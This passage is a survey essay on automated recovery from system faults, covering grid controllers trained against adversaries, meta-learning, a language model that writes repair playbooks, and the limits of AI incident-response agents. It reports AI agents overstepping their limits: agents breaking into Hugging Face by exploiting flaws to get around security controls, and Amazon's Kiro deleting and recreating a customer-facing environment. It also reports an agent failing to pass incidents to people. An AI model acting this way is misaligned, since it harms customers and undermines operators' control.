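The simplest way to widen the range of faults is parameter randomisation, in which the simulator changes properties of the system at random between episodes. In the earlier example, shedding load loses 10 units of reward, while redirecting traffic loses 50 if it leads to a collapse. Suppose redirecting brings the receiving servers to 93% of their official limit, and they collapse at once if that exceeds their true limit. If the simulator treats the official limit as correct, the policy learns to redirect. If the simulator instead draws the true limit for each episode uniformly from between 90% and 100% of the official one, redirecting causes a collapse in 30% of episodes and loses 15 units on average, so the policy learns to shed load.

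The designer didn't need to know why the limit might be lower. A lock, a memory leak or a bad update would all have the same effect in this simulator, so one random number can represent many faults that nobody has thought of. But the result depends heavily on the range from which that number is drawn. If the true limit varied only between 92% and 100%, redirecting would lose 6.25 units on average and the policy would go back to redirecting. If the real servers never collapse below 95%, the wider range teaches the policy to turn customers away unnecessarily. Past incidents help little in choosing the range, because it concerns failures that haven't happened yet.

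*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes a similar idea in one track of the 2020 Learning to Run a Power Network competition. Competitors trained on data from five energy mixes, with renewables supplying between 10% and 30% of the power, and the organisers then tested them on unseen conditions. However, those conditions came from within a known range, and a new fault mode has no such range.

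### An opponent that looks for the worst fault

Random variation wastes many episodes on faults that do little harm. Training can instead include an opponent, a second program that picks the faults. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held from 2019 to 2023, programs kept a simulated grid supplied, mainly by changing how power lines connect at substations. One 2020 track included a fairly simple opponent that did not learn. It followed a written rule, cutting one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times.

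Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained an opponent by rewarding it whenever the grid controller lost reward. In full, this is the problem

max over θ, min over θ′, of J(θ, θ′),

where θ (theta) stands for the controller's parameters, θ′ for the opponent's, and J for the controller's expected return. Training both together can be slow and unstable, so the researchers trained the opponent first, froze it, and then trained the controller against it. They started from a controller that had already learned to run the grid, because training from scratch under attack worked badly.

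The controller won one of the 2020 competitions. The table shows how many five-minute steps, out of a maximum of 864 (three days), it survived on a grid of 36 substations. Each row is a kind of training, and each column is a kind of attack.

| Opponent in training | No attacks | Random lines | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random lines | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
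| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned opponent | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned opponent helped the controller under every kind of attack, including two that were not used in training, and also when there was no attack. Training on random cuts helped much less, and not at all against the learned opponent. The choice of faults therefore seems to matter a great deal, and adding more at random may achieve little. Even the best controller lasted only about 28 hours under the learned opponent's attacks.

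Pan and colleagues let the opponent cut only about a sixth of the lines, and they excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. This makes sense for training, since a controller can't learn to prevent a blackout that no action would prevent. But it also means the experiment left out the most damaging cuts.

Other evidence on opponents is mixed. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) reports that controllers trained with an opponent also did better in a competition without one, but notes that the comparison included only one strong controller from that competition. In the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a controller trained with an opponent did slightly better under attack but worse in normal conditions than the same type trained without one. But controllers can fail much sooner under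 faults that were left out of their training. Malik's learned policy, running without its guard, survived an average of 164 of 200 steps in normal conditions but fewer than 50 after a forced line outage.

### How often trained grid controllers still fail

Zetto and colleagues built a controller with one of the best recent results. It resembles AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and tries out sequences of actions in a simulator before choosing one. On a small grid with 14 buses, it kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of each 28-day episode, compared with 10.5% for a controller that did nothing.

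An operator would rather know how many episodes ended in a blackout, which Zetto and colleagues did not report. Their other figures allow a rough estimate. The average episode lost 127 of its 8,064 steps, with a standard deviation of 515. Because an episode without a blackout loses no steps, the share of failed episodes must be at least

127² / (127² + 515²) ≈ 6%.

If fewer had failed, each failure would have lost more steps and the results would have varied more. Both figures are averages over four training runs, so the bound is approximate. The paper also mentions no attacks on power lines, so this appears to be the failure rate in normal operation.

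*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) deals directly with cascades and reports failures. Its policy controls each generator's power output. After training, the policy ran for another 1,000 episodes on each of two grids.

| Rule for the generators | Failed episodes, 14 buses | Failed episodes, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 4.5% | 2.2% |
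| Random output | 48.0% | 48.3% |
| Always full power | 6.7% | 91.6% |
| Always half power | 14.4% | 3.0% |

The researchers trained a separate policy for each grid, and both policies did well, while each fixed rule did badly on at least one grid. But an operator could also choose a separate rule for each grid. On the larger grid, keeping every generator at half power failed in 3.0% of episodes, compared with 2.2% for the learned policy, a difference that chance could explain.

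Success on a small grid may not carry over to a large one. In the benchmark *RL2Grid* (2025), standard learning algorithms reached a survival rate of up to 0.99 on a 14-bus grid, but at most 0.29 on a 36-bus grid and 0.19 on a 118-bus grid.

It's also unclear how much of the success comes from learning. Zetto and colleagues suggested that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in the search and in physics-based rules than in the learned policy. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) compared a learned policy with a program that simulated every available action one step ahead. On the 14-bus grid, both survived an average of 2,017 steps, but the learned policy decided about six times faster. On a 36-substation grid, it earned about 95% as much reward in roughly a two-hundredth of the time. That speed is valuable during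 a cascade, but both methods need an accurate simulator of the grid, the policy during training and the program when choosing an action. Engineers know the physics of power lines well but have no comparable equations for software defects.

### Training for fast adaptation

Meta-learning accepts that the next system will differ from every training system and prepares the learner to adjust quickly. In MESA, Luo and colleagues applied it to the risk estimate used in Recovery RL, which decides when a backup policy should take over. Ordinary training would look for the parameters ψ (psi) that give the lowest average error across all training systems. MESA looks for a starting point that gives a low error after a small correction:

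minimise the average over systems i of L_i(ψ − α∇L_i(ψ)).

Here L_i is the error on system i, and the expression in brackets is the result of adjusting the parameters once, by a step of size α, using data from that system. The method has three stages:

1. Train the risk estimate on recorded behaviour from several systems, including many violations.
2. Adjust it with a small set of records from the new system, and train the backup policy on the same records.
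3. Let the learner work on the new system while the risk estimate and backup policy protect it and continue to learn.

The experiments used simulated robots. In one experiment, a two-legged running robot had lost power in a joint, and the training data came from robots with other failed joints. MESA reduced violations by up to half compared with earlier methods, and the robots performed their tasks about as well. The advantage was much smaller in simple navigation tasks, where the safe actions were similar in every version and pooling all the data worked nearly as well.

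In a more demanding test, the training data included only total joint failures, but the test joints kept between 50% and 95% of their power. MESA again had fewer violations than a learner trained on the pooled data. This is some of the best evidence that a policy can prepare for one kind of failure by practising on another, though losing part of a joint's power may be easier to handle than losing all of it.

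The second stage is the obstacle to using MESA in a live outage. For the running robot, the adjustment worked well with 10,000 recorded steps (ten episodes) from the new system, but worse with half as many. If violations were as common in those ten episodes as in the full set, about 600 of the steps were in violation. A simulated robot can fail that often without harm, but an operator facing a new kind of outage has records only of the outage in progress, not of ten earlier ones.

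MESA doesn't appear to have a direct successor in cloud repair, though power engineers have explored meta-learning for emergency control in a paper cited by *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025). Other researchers have tried simpler ways of adapting after deployment. In *Learning Recovery Strategies for Dynamic Self-healing in Reactive Systems* (2024), Sanabria, Dusparic and Cardozo had developers write only a test for bad states. When the test detected one, the software learned a repair from the corrective actions that people or other programs took. In a toy application that tracked a mouse pointer, it detected and recovered from 55% to 92% of failures. In a simulated sensor network, it matched the existing repairs and also recovered from some situations that the original software could not handle. But it can't help until it has observed a bad state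 and its correction, so a person or another program still has to handle the first occurrence.

### A language model that practises on injected faults

In *E2E-REME*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used the training loop on a language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model receives a diagnosis and writes a playbook, a script of repair steps that software can run directly. The researchers built a benchmark called MicroRemed for training and testing. It starts a real application, injects a fault, runs the model's playbook, checks whether the fault is gone, and restores the application.

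MicroRemed includes three applications, one of them the Train Ticket system that Dai and colleagues also used. It can inject seven types of fault: overloaded processors, memory and storage, lost or delayed network messages, failed containers, and wrong configurations. Training has three stages:

1. The model imitates the successful repairs of a stronger model.
2. It practises on injected faults. It makes several attempts at each one, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.
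3. After deployment, it learns from its failures. When an engineer has to correct one of its playbooks, training makes the engineer's version more likely and the model's own version less likely.

The score in the second stage is

R = success + 0.1 × structure + 0.1 × execution + 0.5 × brevity − 2 × unsafe.

The success term is 1 if the fault is gone and 0 otherwise. The next three terms reward a well-formed playbook, steps that run without errors, and concise reasoning. The last term is 1 if the playbook contains an unsafe operation. If the middle three terms are each at most 1, a successful but unsafe repair scores at most −0.3. A harmless failure scores higher, so the reward favors leaving a fault alone when the model can find only an unsafe repair.

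The trained model repaired between 71% and 96% of faults, depending on the application and the difficulty. None of the nine larger general-purpose models compared with it reached 50% in any setting. The strongest, Qwen3-Plus, repaired between 31% and 48%. The paper reports an average lead over Qwen3-Plus of 49 percentage points, but the lead is about 44 points in its detailed results. A typical repair took the trained model 40 to 55 seconds.

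Most of the improvement came from practice, as the results on one of the applications show:

| Training so far | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 21% | 16% |
| After imitation | 35% | 24% | 23% |
| After practice on injected faults | 87% | 86% | 70% |
| After learning from corrections | 96% | 90% | 79% |

Imitating good repairs hardly helped, while practising on injected faults raised the success rate by more than 50 points. This strongly supports generating failures instead of relying on records, at least for faults that the generator can produce.

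The experiment provides much less evidence about new faults. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the model on a benchmark with the same seven fault types, and they reported no tests on others. The model's input also identifies the faulty service and the type of fault. With a new type of fault, that diagnosis would be missing or wrong, as it was for Microsoft's engineers during the first hours of the November outage.

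The researchers also tried the model on three real services they had not specifically trained it for. According to times engineers recorded by hand, it shortened repairs by 76% to 81%, compared with 57% to 74% for the better of two existing tools. So the skill seems to carry over to new systems. But the paper doesn't describe the incidents, so some or all may have been familiar faults.

MicroRemed also checks for success too narrowly. If the injected fault overloads one service's processor, the benchmark checks only that processor. A playbook that sent the service's traffic to its neighbours and overloaded them would count as a success unless it contained an operation that the penalty treats as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that real faults are far more varied than their seven types and that the model could still break a system, and they recommended further safeguards before full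 deployment.

### What the generator leaves out

Critics object that a generator produces only the faults its designers thought to write code for, such as a full disk or a delayed message. A learned opponent has the same limit, because it can only choose among those faults. The opponents in the power-network competitions could cut lines, but they could not corrupt a measurement or make a line's safety relay fail. The test system can also differ from the real one in a way that hides the fault, as happened when Microsoft ran load tests on machines with fewer processor cores.

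Even known faults combine in too many ways to practise them all. Dai and colleagues had 11 types of fault and 41 services. If every type can strike every service, and each test takes five minutes, the numbers grow as follows:

| Faults at the same time | Combinations | Time to test each once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 451 | 1.6 days |
| 2 | 101,475 | 352 days |
| 3 | 15,187,425 | 144 years |

These figures ignore the order and timing of the faults and the level of traffic, all of which can matter. The November outage came from such a combination, whereas the competitions kept faults separate. In the 2021 edition, the opponent attacked the same ten lines and never several at once, according to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021). The organisers did not want an opponent so aggressive that the competition became unrealistic. Engineers can run many tests in parallel, and an opponent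 can concentrate on the most harmful combinations, but each additional fault still multiplies the number of combinations by hundreds.

### Whether new faults have familiar effects

Supporters reply that a policy doesn't need to have been trained on every cause, because many causes have the same few effects. A cut cable, a bad update and a surge of customers can all overload the remaining servers. A policy that has learned to handle overload may cope even when nobody has listed the cause. Metastable failures support the first part of this argument, that different causes can have the same effect, since many different triggers can start the same retry loop.

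The grid experiments offer some support for the second part. The controller trained against a learned opponent also did better when other rules chose the lines, and Vu and colleagues' policy coped with a short circuit at a bus where it had never been trained on one. Zetto and colleagues' controller learned fastest and most steadily when its only input was the load on each line, and it then performed about as well as with full measurements, including voltages and customer demand. This suggests that a policy can often manage an overload without information about its cause.

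But in these cases the fault was familiar, and only its place or pattern was new. A direct test of transfer would be to train a policy on six of MicroRemed's seven fault types, test it on the seventh, and repeat until each type had been left out once. MESA's test on partly failed joints comes closest, but MESA needed data from the new failure first.

Faults with the same effect can also need different repairs. High load, for example, could mean either a surge of customers or a loss of servers. The argument from shared effects is therefore more convincing for repairs that reduce load, such as shedding requests, than for repairs that move it. Shedding load helps whether the cause is a surge, a broken cable or a defect that appears only under heavy load. Redirecting traffic helps only if the servers that receive it don't have the same defect, and a policy can't learn that from the load alone.

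## The case for leaving unfamiliar faults to simple automation and people

If load readings can't show whether redirecting traffic is safe, a designer can bar any policy, learned or hand-written, from making that choice. The most cautious engineers would do this for every unfamiliar fault, limiting automatic recovery to a few simple actions with predictable effects and calling a person for everything else. Their main reason is that recovery software is part of the system it repairs, so it adds new ways for the system to fail, and these become harder to foresee as the software becomes more complex. Most of the 75 failed recoveries that Li and colleagues collected were automatic, so the problem doesn't depend on learning.

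### What an agent does before it calls a person

*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) proposes that AI agents, rather than on-call engineers, respond first to alerts. Tane argues that teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers too often, so they miss weak signals such as a slightly longer queue, which an agent could investigate at almost no cost. The agent would close false alarms with an explanation, fix what it could through automation or a proposed code change, and call a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a product for this, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but his suggested first step is cautious. A team would give an agent read access for its noisiest alert and spend two weeks comparing the agent's conclusions with its engineers'.

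Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, responded a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He started from Ashby's law, a principle of control theory that says a controller needs more complexity to handle a larger range of conditions. An AI agent may be complex enough to handle very many conditions, but that complexity makes it harder for people to predict what the agent and the system will do together. Hochstein thinks unexpected behaviour by complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, and cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example.

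Hochstein also pointed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls, a step that a human colleague would have considered unreasonable. He expects more advanced models to behave in more complex ways without becoming more like people.

Hochstein predicts that some teams will do what Tane proposes, and that in many cases the agents will repair the fault. He then expects a complex incident that the agents cannot handle but will try to repair anyway, making it worse. People will join late and will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein does not go on to call for simpler automation, but his prediction is one of the best arguments for it.

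The two men disagree mainly about what an agent will do just before it calls someone. Invented numbers can illustrate why this matters. Suppose agents resolve 990 of 1,000 incidents, saving an hour on each, but prolong the other ten by attempting repairs. The team saves time overall unless those attempts add more than 99 hours per incident on average. But if those ten are serious outages that harm a hundred times as many customers per hour as routine ones, the agents do more harm than good once the attempts add about one hour each. Tane's plan therefore depends on agents recognising unfamiliar faults before they act.

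### Recovery that needs no decision

Some failures need no emergency repair if the system already has enough spare capacity. Amazon's engineers call this static stability, meaning that a system keeps running on its existing resources and configuration when something it depends on fails. *Static stability using Availability Zones*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes a service spread across three zones, which are separate sites with their own power supplies. Amazon runs each zone at 66% of the load it has been tested for. If one zone fails, the other two can carry all the traffic without any new servers.

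With n zones, each can run at (n − 1)/n of its tested load, and the service needs 1/(n − 1) more capacity than it normally uses:

| Zones | Normal load on each | Extra capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 33% |
| 6 | 83% | 20% |

AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* acknowledges that launching servers only after a failure costs less. But this works less well in a large failure, because the surviving zones may not have enough capacity and the software that launches servers may not be working.

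Amazon calls that software the control plane. To launch one server, it has to find a physical machine, attach storage and a network connection, create credentials and install security rules. The data plane, which keeps existing servers running, is much simpler. The control plane has more parts that can fail, and a recovery plan that relies on it needs those parts to work when the rest of the system is already in trouble. AWS's *Static stability* concludes that the most reliable recovery methods need the fewest changes. A learned recovery policy would be part of the control plane and would make it more complex.

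Amazon also keeps some traffic within a single zone. Suppose one of three zones has a partial fault that health checks miss, and a request passes through N services, each of which picks a zone at random. The chance of avoiding the faulty zone is

(2/3)ᴺ,

which is 44% for two services and 13% for five. If the request stays in the zone where it started, the chance is 67% however many services it uses.

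Static stability still requires some automatic repair, because a load balancer has to send traffic away from a failed zone. In the three-zone example, this raises the load on the other two from 67% to 100% of the tested level. If a hidden defect makes servers lock up at 95%, both will fail. The design therefore depends on accurate load tests, and Microsoft's tests had missed the defect behind the November outage.

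### Cloudflare's slower changes

Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. In both cases, its software failed on input it wasn't written to handle. In 2026 Cloudflare completed a programme called "Fail Small" to limit the harm from such mistakes. Most configuration changes used to reach its whole network at once. Now a tool called Snapstone releases them gradually, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses any change that causes trouble.

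Cloudflare also decided in advance what its software should do with a configuration it can't use:

1. Keep running on the last known good configuration.
2. If that isn't available, either let traffic through with reduced functions or stop it, depending on which engineers judged less harmful for that service.

Cloudflare runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and changes go to free customers first. One of these services runs customers' own programs. A bad change to it should now affect only a small share of free customers before Cloudflare's systems automatically detect and reverse it. Gradual releases can still be frequent, as this service received more than 50 releases in one week.

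Cloudflare believes this work would have prevented both outages. It would probably have done much less against the defect at Microsoft, which caused no visible trouble for more than three months. A gradual release would have passed every health check, and by November the last known good configuration would have included the defect.

Reversing changes may also get harder as AI speeds up programming. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe this problem at Google, where returning to an older version could remove dozens of newer changes, including security fixes. They recommend switching off only the faulty feature where possible, and having AI write a targeted fix.

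### What language models do well in an incident

Alex Palcuie helps keep the Claude models running at Anthropic, which develops them. In his March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he said that Claude could not take over his on-call work, although he often turns to it before he checks his monitoring screens. He considers it superhuman at collecting evidence, because it can search many logs at once and doesn't get tired.

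One New Year's Eve, for example, Claude investigated a rise in server errors and traced them to a bug that appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images. It then found that about 200 accounts were sending such requests, and that these accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 created in the same period. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have reported a software bug and stopped there.

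Claude is much less reliable at working out causes. The servers that run it store intermediate results for text they have already processed. When they lose these results, they must redo the calculations, so requests roughly double just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly recommended more servers after looking at the resulting graph, even though Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. An instruction about this case helped, but he expects similar mistakes in other cases. Microsoft's engineers faced much the same confusion in the first hours of the November outage.

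*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one case in which an agent at Amazon avoided that mistake. An alarm suggested that an AI model had run short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that two groups accounted for 96.5% of the errors. The remaining explanation was that the groups had uneven limits, and checking this exposed a bug in another system.

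Somarouthu's team runs Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, and built the agent from it. The agent can consult 107 guides to specific kinds of incident, and it uses models from three companies for difficult judgements. If the models' answers differ, it looks for more evidence. After an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning, it produced a diagnosis in 13 minutes and 35 seconds, and an engineer then chose what to do.

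The agent has read-only access to the cloud accounts it investigates, so a wrong diagnosis can't change anything in them until someone acts on it. This limit matters more for safety than the fact that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads, because an agent with write access could read thousands of logs and then delete a database with one command.

### Which agents can act without approval

Other companies draw the line between diagnosis and repair in different places.

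Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes using Claude as the first responder when the company's systems for building and testing software fail. Claude posts its first analysis after a median of 14 minutes, and an engineer usually reviews any code change it proposes. A separate agent can gradually turn new features on or off, using the permissions of the engineer who created it.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's AI Operator carries out repairs for minor incidents by itself but needs a person's approval for critical ones. A separate component first simulates each repair, checks that it relates to an open incident and looks for conflicts with other repairs. If the risk seems too high, the component sends the repair to a person for approval. Engineers can also stop every agent at once with an emergency control.

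NeuBird sells an agent that directs the response to an incident. In an interview reported in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), the company's president said the agent can release security patches within seconds, subject to the customer's own approvals. AWS has published a recipe that sends an automatically generated repair plan to Kiro, which then runs unattended with permission to write files and execute commands. The harm such a run could do depends on what its credentials allow it to change.

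| System | What it can do by itself | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro triage agent | Investigate and post a diagnosis | Choose the response |
| Claude for Anthropic's build and test failures | Investigate and propose fixes | Review most fixes |
| Google's AI Operator | Repair minor incidents | Approve critical repairs |
| NeuBird's agent | Direct the response and release patches | Set policies and approvals |
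| AWS recipe with Kiro | Write files and run commands from a repair plan | Set its permissions |

The clearest measured benefits at Google come from agents that only help people investigate. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers a suggested cause reduced the average time to limit an incident's harm by 10%. Automatically assembled monitoring screens reduced it by about 44% for the incidents they covered. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no similar figure for AI Operator, though it has handled thousands of incidents. A cautious team could therefore get some of AI's benefit without letting it change anything.

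### Two accounts of the Kiro disruption

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes a December 2025 disruption at AWS involving its AI coding tool, Kiro. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The disruption interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool. In both cases, the tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and nobody else had to approve the changes. A senior AWS employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

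Amazon blamed the December disruption on an engineer whose access permissions were broader than expected, not on AI, and called the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence. It said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action, and that Kiro asks for permission by default. According to Amazon, the disruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. The second incident affected no AWS service used by customers.

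Both explanations could be partly right. Kiro may have chosen a destructive repair, and the engineer's permissions may have allowed it to go ahead. Amazon addressed the permissions by introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Without logs showing what the engineer asked for and what Kiro proposed, outsiders can't tell whether a person would have made the same mistake.

Even if Amazon's account is correct, the incident is a reason to keep agents' permissions separate from people's. An agent may use excessive access to finish a task, even if an engineer with the same access may never use it. Google prohibits agents from using their developers' standing credentials for this reason.

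### When people are too slow or out of practice

Relying on people has serious drawbacks too. Palcuie described engineers in small teams who answer one alert at 3 a.m. and another at 4:30, then have to attend a 9 a.m. meeting. Tired people make mistakes, and even rested people may be too slow. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, the grid collapsed within about half a minute of the first large loss of generation, too quickly for anyone to diagnose the problem and choose a repair.

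Fast failures require automation, but the automation doesn't have to be learned. Grid operators have long used relays that disconnect equipment or customers when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. These rules can fail too. Automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal started during the collapse but did not stop it, so a cautious operator can't assume that an old, simple rule will work on a new fault.

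Loss of skill is a less obvious problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people, who then get little practice and face mainly the hardest cases. She concluded that highly reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to take over.

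For example, suppose four engineers share 100 incidents a year, so each handles 25. If software takes over the 95 easiest, each engineer handles about one a year, and it is likely to be difficult. This happens whether the software is a language model or a written rule, so simple automation doesn't avoid the problem.

Palcuie worries about the same loss of practice. If Claude finds the cause and proposes the repair, the engineer who approves it may learn very little. Approval can also become a habit. In the conference talk *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko (2026) claimed that people "rubber-stamp" AI suggestions, which would make a human check much weaker than it appears.

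When AI Operator can't find the cause of an incident, it hands the incident to a person. That person will need repair skills, probably during an unusually hard incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues nonetheless consider it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills that can't keep up with the growth of Google's systems. They want engineers to design safeguards and judge agents' work instead.

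Cloudflare created backup ways to reach 18 important internal services in case an outage disabled the usual ones. In April 2026, more than 200 staff practised these emergency procedures in a drill. Although drills can't include every new fault, they can teach people to get access, stop automation and coordinate under pressure, which most large incidents require.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries issued joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as power stations. The agencies advised operators to keep people responsible for oversight, plan for the AI to fail safely, and guard against staff losing the skills to work without it. People can supervise a slow process as it runs, but when a failure takes only seconds, they have to supervise by approving the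 automatic rules beforehand.

### What learning added to a fixed rule

A designer who needs automation still has to decide whether it should learn. Benzon (2026), in *Using RL-based Agent to Detect and Remediate ETL Pipeline Failures*, compared a learned policy with an equivalent set of fixed rules. Her system repairs failed jobs that collect data from several sources, convert them to a common format and store the result. A job may fail because data from a source arrives late or a date is in the wrong format.

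The system describes each failure by its category, risk level, number of retries so far, the severity of any change in the data's structure, and the quality of the data. It chooses one of six actions: retry, convert the data, roll back, quarantine the output, call a person, or only log the problem. It uses tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each situation, so engineers can see why it chose an action. When the fault is critical, a separate safety rule replaces passive choices, such as logging, with a call to a person.

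Benzon tested the system on synthetic failures in 30 runs:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Learned policy compared with equivalent fixed rules | No difference in success rate (±0.19 percentage points) |
| Fixed rules compared with random actions | Success rate 15.63 points higher |
| Safety rule on compared with off | Share of incidents handled without a person about 15 points lower |

Choosing actions sensibly mattered a great deal, but the problem was small enough for a person to write rules that worked as well as learned choices.

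In Benzon's recovery test, the agent resolved 74.6% of incidents and didn't call a person in 88.6%, so in at least 14% it neither resolved the problem nor called anyone. The current version of the test code doesn't apply the safety rule in this experiment, and the rule might have caught some of these cases. Even so, the result is a small-scale example of how an agent can fail to pass a difficult incident to people who might solve it.

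The test was limited because its failures were synthetic and the system treated each incident as a single decision, which excluded the long sequences of choices where reinforcement learning could be most useful. Benzon expects learning to help more when records are richer and there are too many situations for people to write rules by hand. She recommends first running the system in shadow mode, where it makes recommendations on realistic incidents but can't act, and comparing its choices with engineers' choices.

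Results from other systems are mixed. Dai and colleagues' learned policy failed almost as often per executed repair as the written runbook did. Narya's bandit adapted when the best response to storage timeouts changed, but it could do so because similar faults kept recurring. When a fault is unfamiliar, the best a learner can do may be to recognise that and call someone.

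## How often faults are new, and whether a policy can tell

Calling a person only for unfamiliar faults works well if those faults are rare and the software can recognise them. A learned policy could then handle the rest, and even cautious engineers would have little reason to object. If new faults are common, people will still do much of the repair work. If the software can't recognise them, it will treat them as familiar and may apply the wrong repair. Hochstein expects this to happen, while Tane's plan depends on agents noticing in time. Researchers have measured how often faults are new and how well software detects them, but rarely on the same system.

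### How many incidents are new

The most direct count of new faults comes from Microsoft's Transport service, which routes about 150 billion emails a day. Chen, Xie and colleagues studied a year of its incidents while building RCACopilot, a system that collects diagnostic data and suggests a cause (*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, 2023). Of 653 incidents, 163 (about 25%) had a new category of root cause. Two of the paper's examples, a malicious attack and a certificate error that blocked logins, were in the highest severity class. Engineers had no written guide for such cases and could lose time searching for one.

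The 25% depends on how finely engineers divide causes into categories. "Full disk" is one category here, but a team that separated disks filled by logs from disks filled by mail would count more new causes. The paper also doesn't define "new" precisely. If it means the first incident in each category that year, some of the 163 causes may have occurred in earlier years, which would make the true share lower.

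*Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) scores how relevant each past incident is to the current one instead of sorting incidents into categories. For 10.7% of incidents, which the paper calls entirely unique, even the best match scored below 0.2. Another 18.8% had a match above 0.8. The remaining 70% or so partly resembled a past incident, so a policy would have to decide how close a match must be for an incident to count as familiar.

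More recent work gives less exact figures. *TSG Suggester* (2026), which describes a tool for finding repair guides, claims that a large share of incidents have happened before and already have a correct repair procedure. But incidents with similar causes can need different repairs. *Diviner* (2026) examines several thousand incidents in systems that rank and recommend content, and finds that the median time to limit the harm varied more than tenfold, even within categories of cause. Some incidents required only reversing a change, while others required engineers to repair data or retrain a model.

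*Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (2022) covers more than 2,000 investigations, in which repeated and non-repeated incidents had similar severity and took similar times to resolve. For typical serious incidents, this doesn't support the idea that new faults do more damage and therefore matter more than their number suggests. The severity comparison covers the "critical" and "high impact" levels, and provides little evidence about a very rare outage that takes down a whole service for a day.

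### Estimating the chance that the next fault is new

A team can estimate this chance from its own records with a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on German Enigma ciphers. As *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) explains, the Good-Turing estimate is the fraction of observations whose type has appeared exactly once:

P(next is new) ≈ N₁ / n.

If 40 of 500 incidents are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 40/500, or 8%.

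Of the 500 recorded incidents, 40 are of a type that occurs only once in the records. Each of those 40 would have been new if it had come last. If the order of the incidents is arbitrary, the next one should have about an 8% chance of being new.

The estimate is reasonably accurate for a sample of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n, where n is the number of incidents. With 500 incidents, the typical error is at most 3.5 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 5% or 11%.

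A policy usually needs more than one past example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that a system has met fewer than some minimum number of times, which helps a designer decide when the system should abstain. Suppose that the same 500 incidents also include 30 types that appeared twice. The chance that the next incident belongs to a type with at most one earlier example is then about

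(40 + 2 × 30) / 500 = 20%.

All of this assumes that incidents are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change, and real incidents violate both conditions. Among the recurring incidents in the Transport data, 93.8% came back within 20 days. One type of invalid customer setting caused 11 incidents in 15 days. Suppose 500 incidents come in 100 bursts of five, and each burst has a new cause. No type appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0%, although one incident in five was new when it happened. Counting each burst as a single incident would correct this, but the result would then be the chance that the next burst, rather than the next incident, is new.

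Software changes are a more serious problem because the estimate describes only the system that produced the records. Microsoft's change of July 2026 introduced a previously impossible fault mode, which no estimate from earlier incidents could have accounted for. A team could use only the incidents since its latest change, but at the Transport service's rate it would need about nine months to collect 500. With 50 incidents, the worst-case error is about 11 percentage points. A low estimate is therefore some evidence that the old system had few unseen kinds of fault left, but much weaker evidence about next month's version.

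### How software can notice an unfamiliar fault

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an observation differs too much from the training data to be trusted. Most methods calculate a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold.

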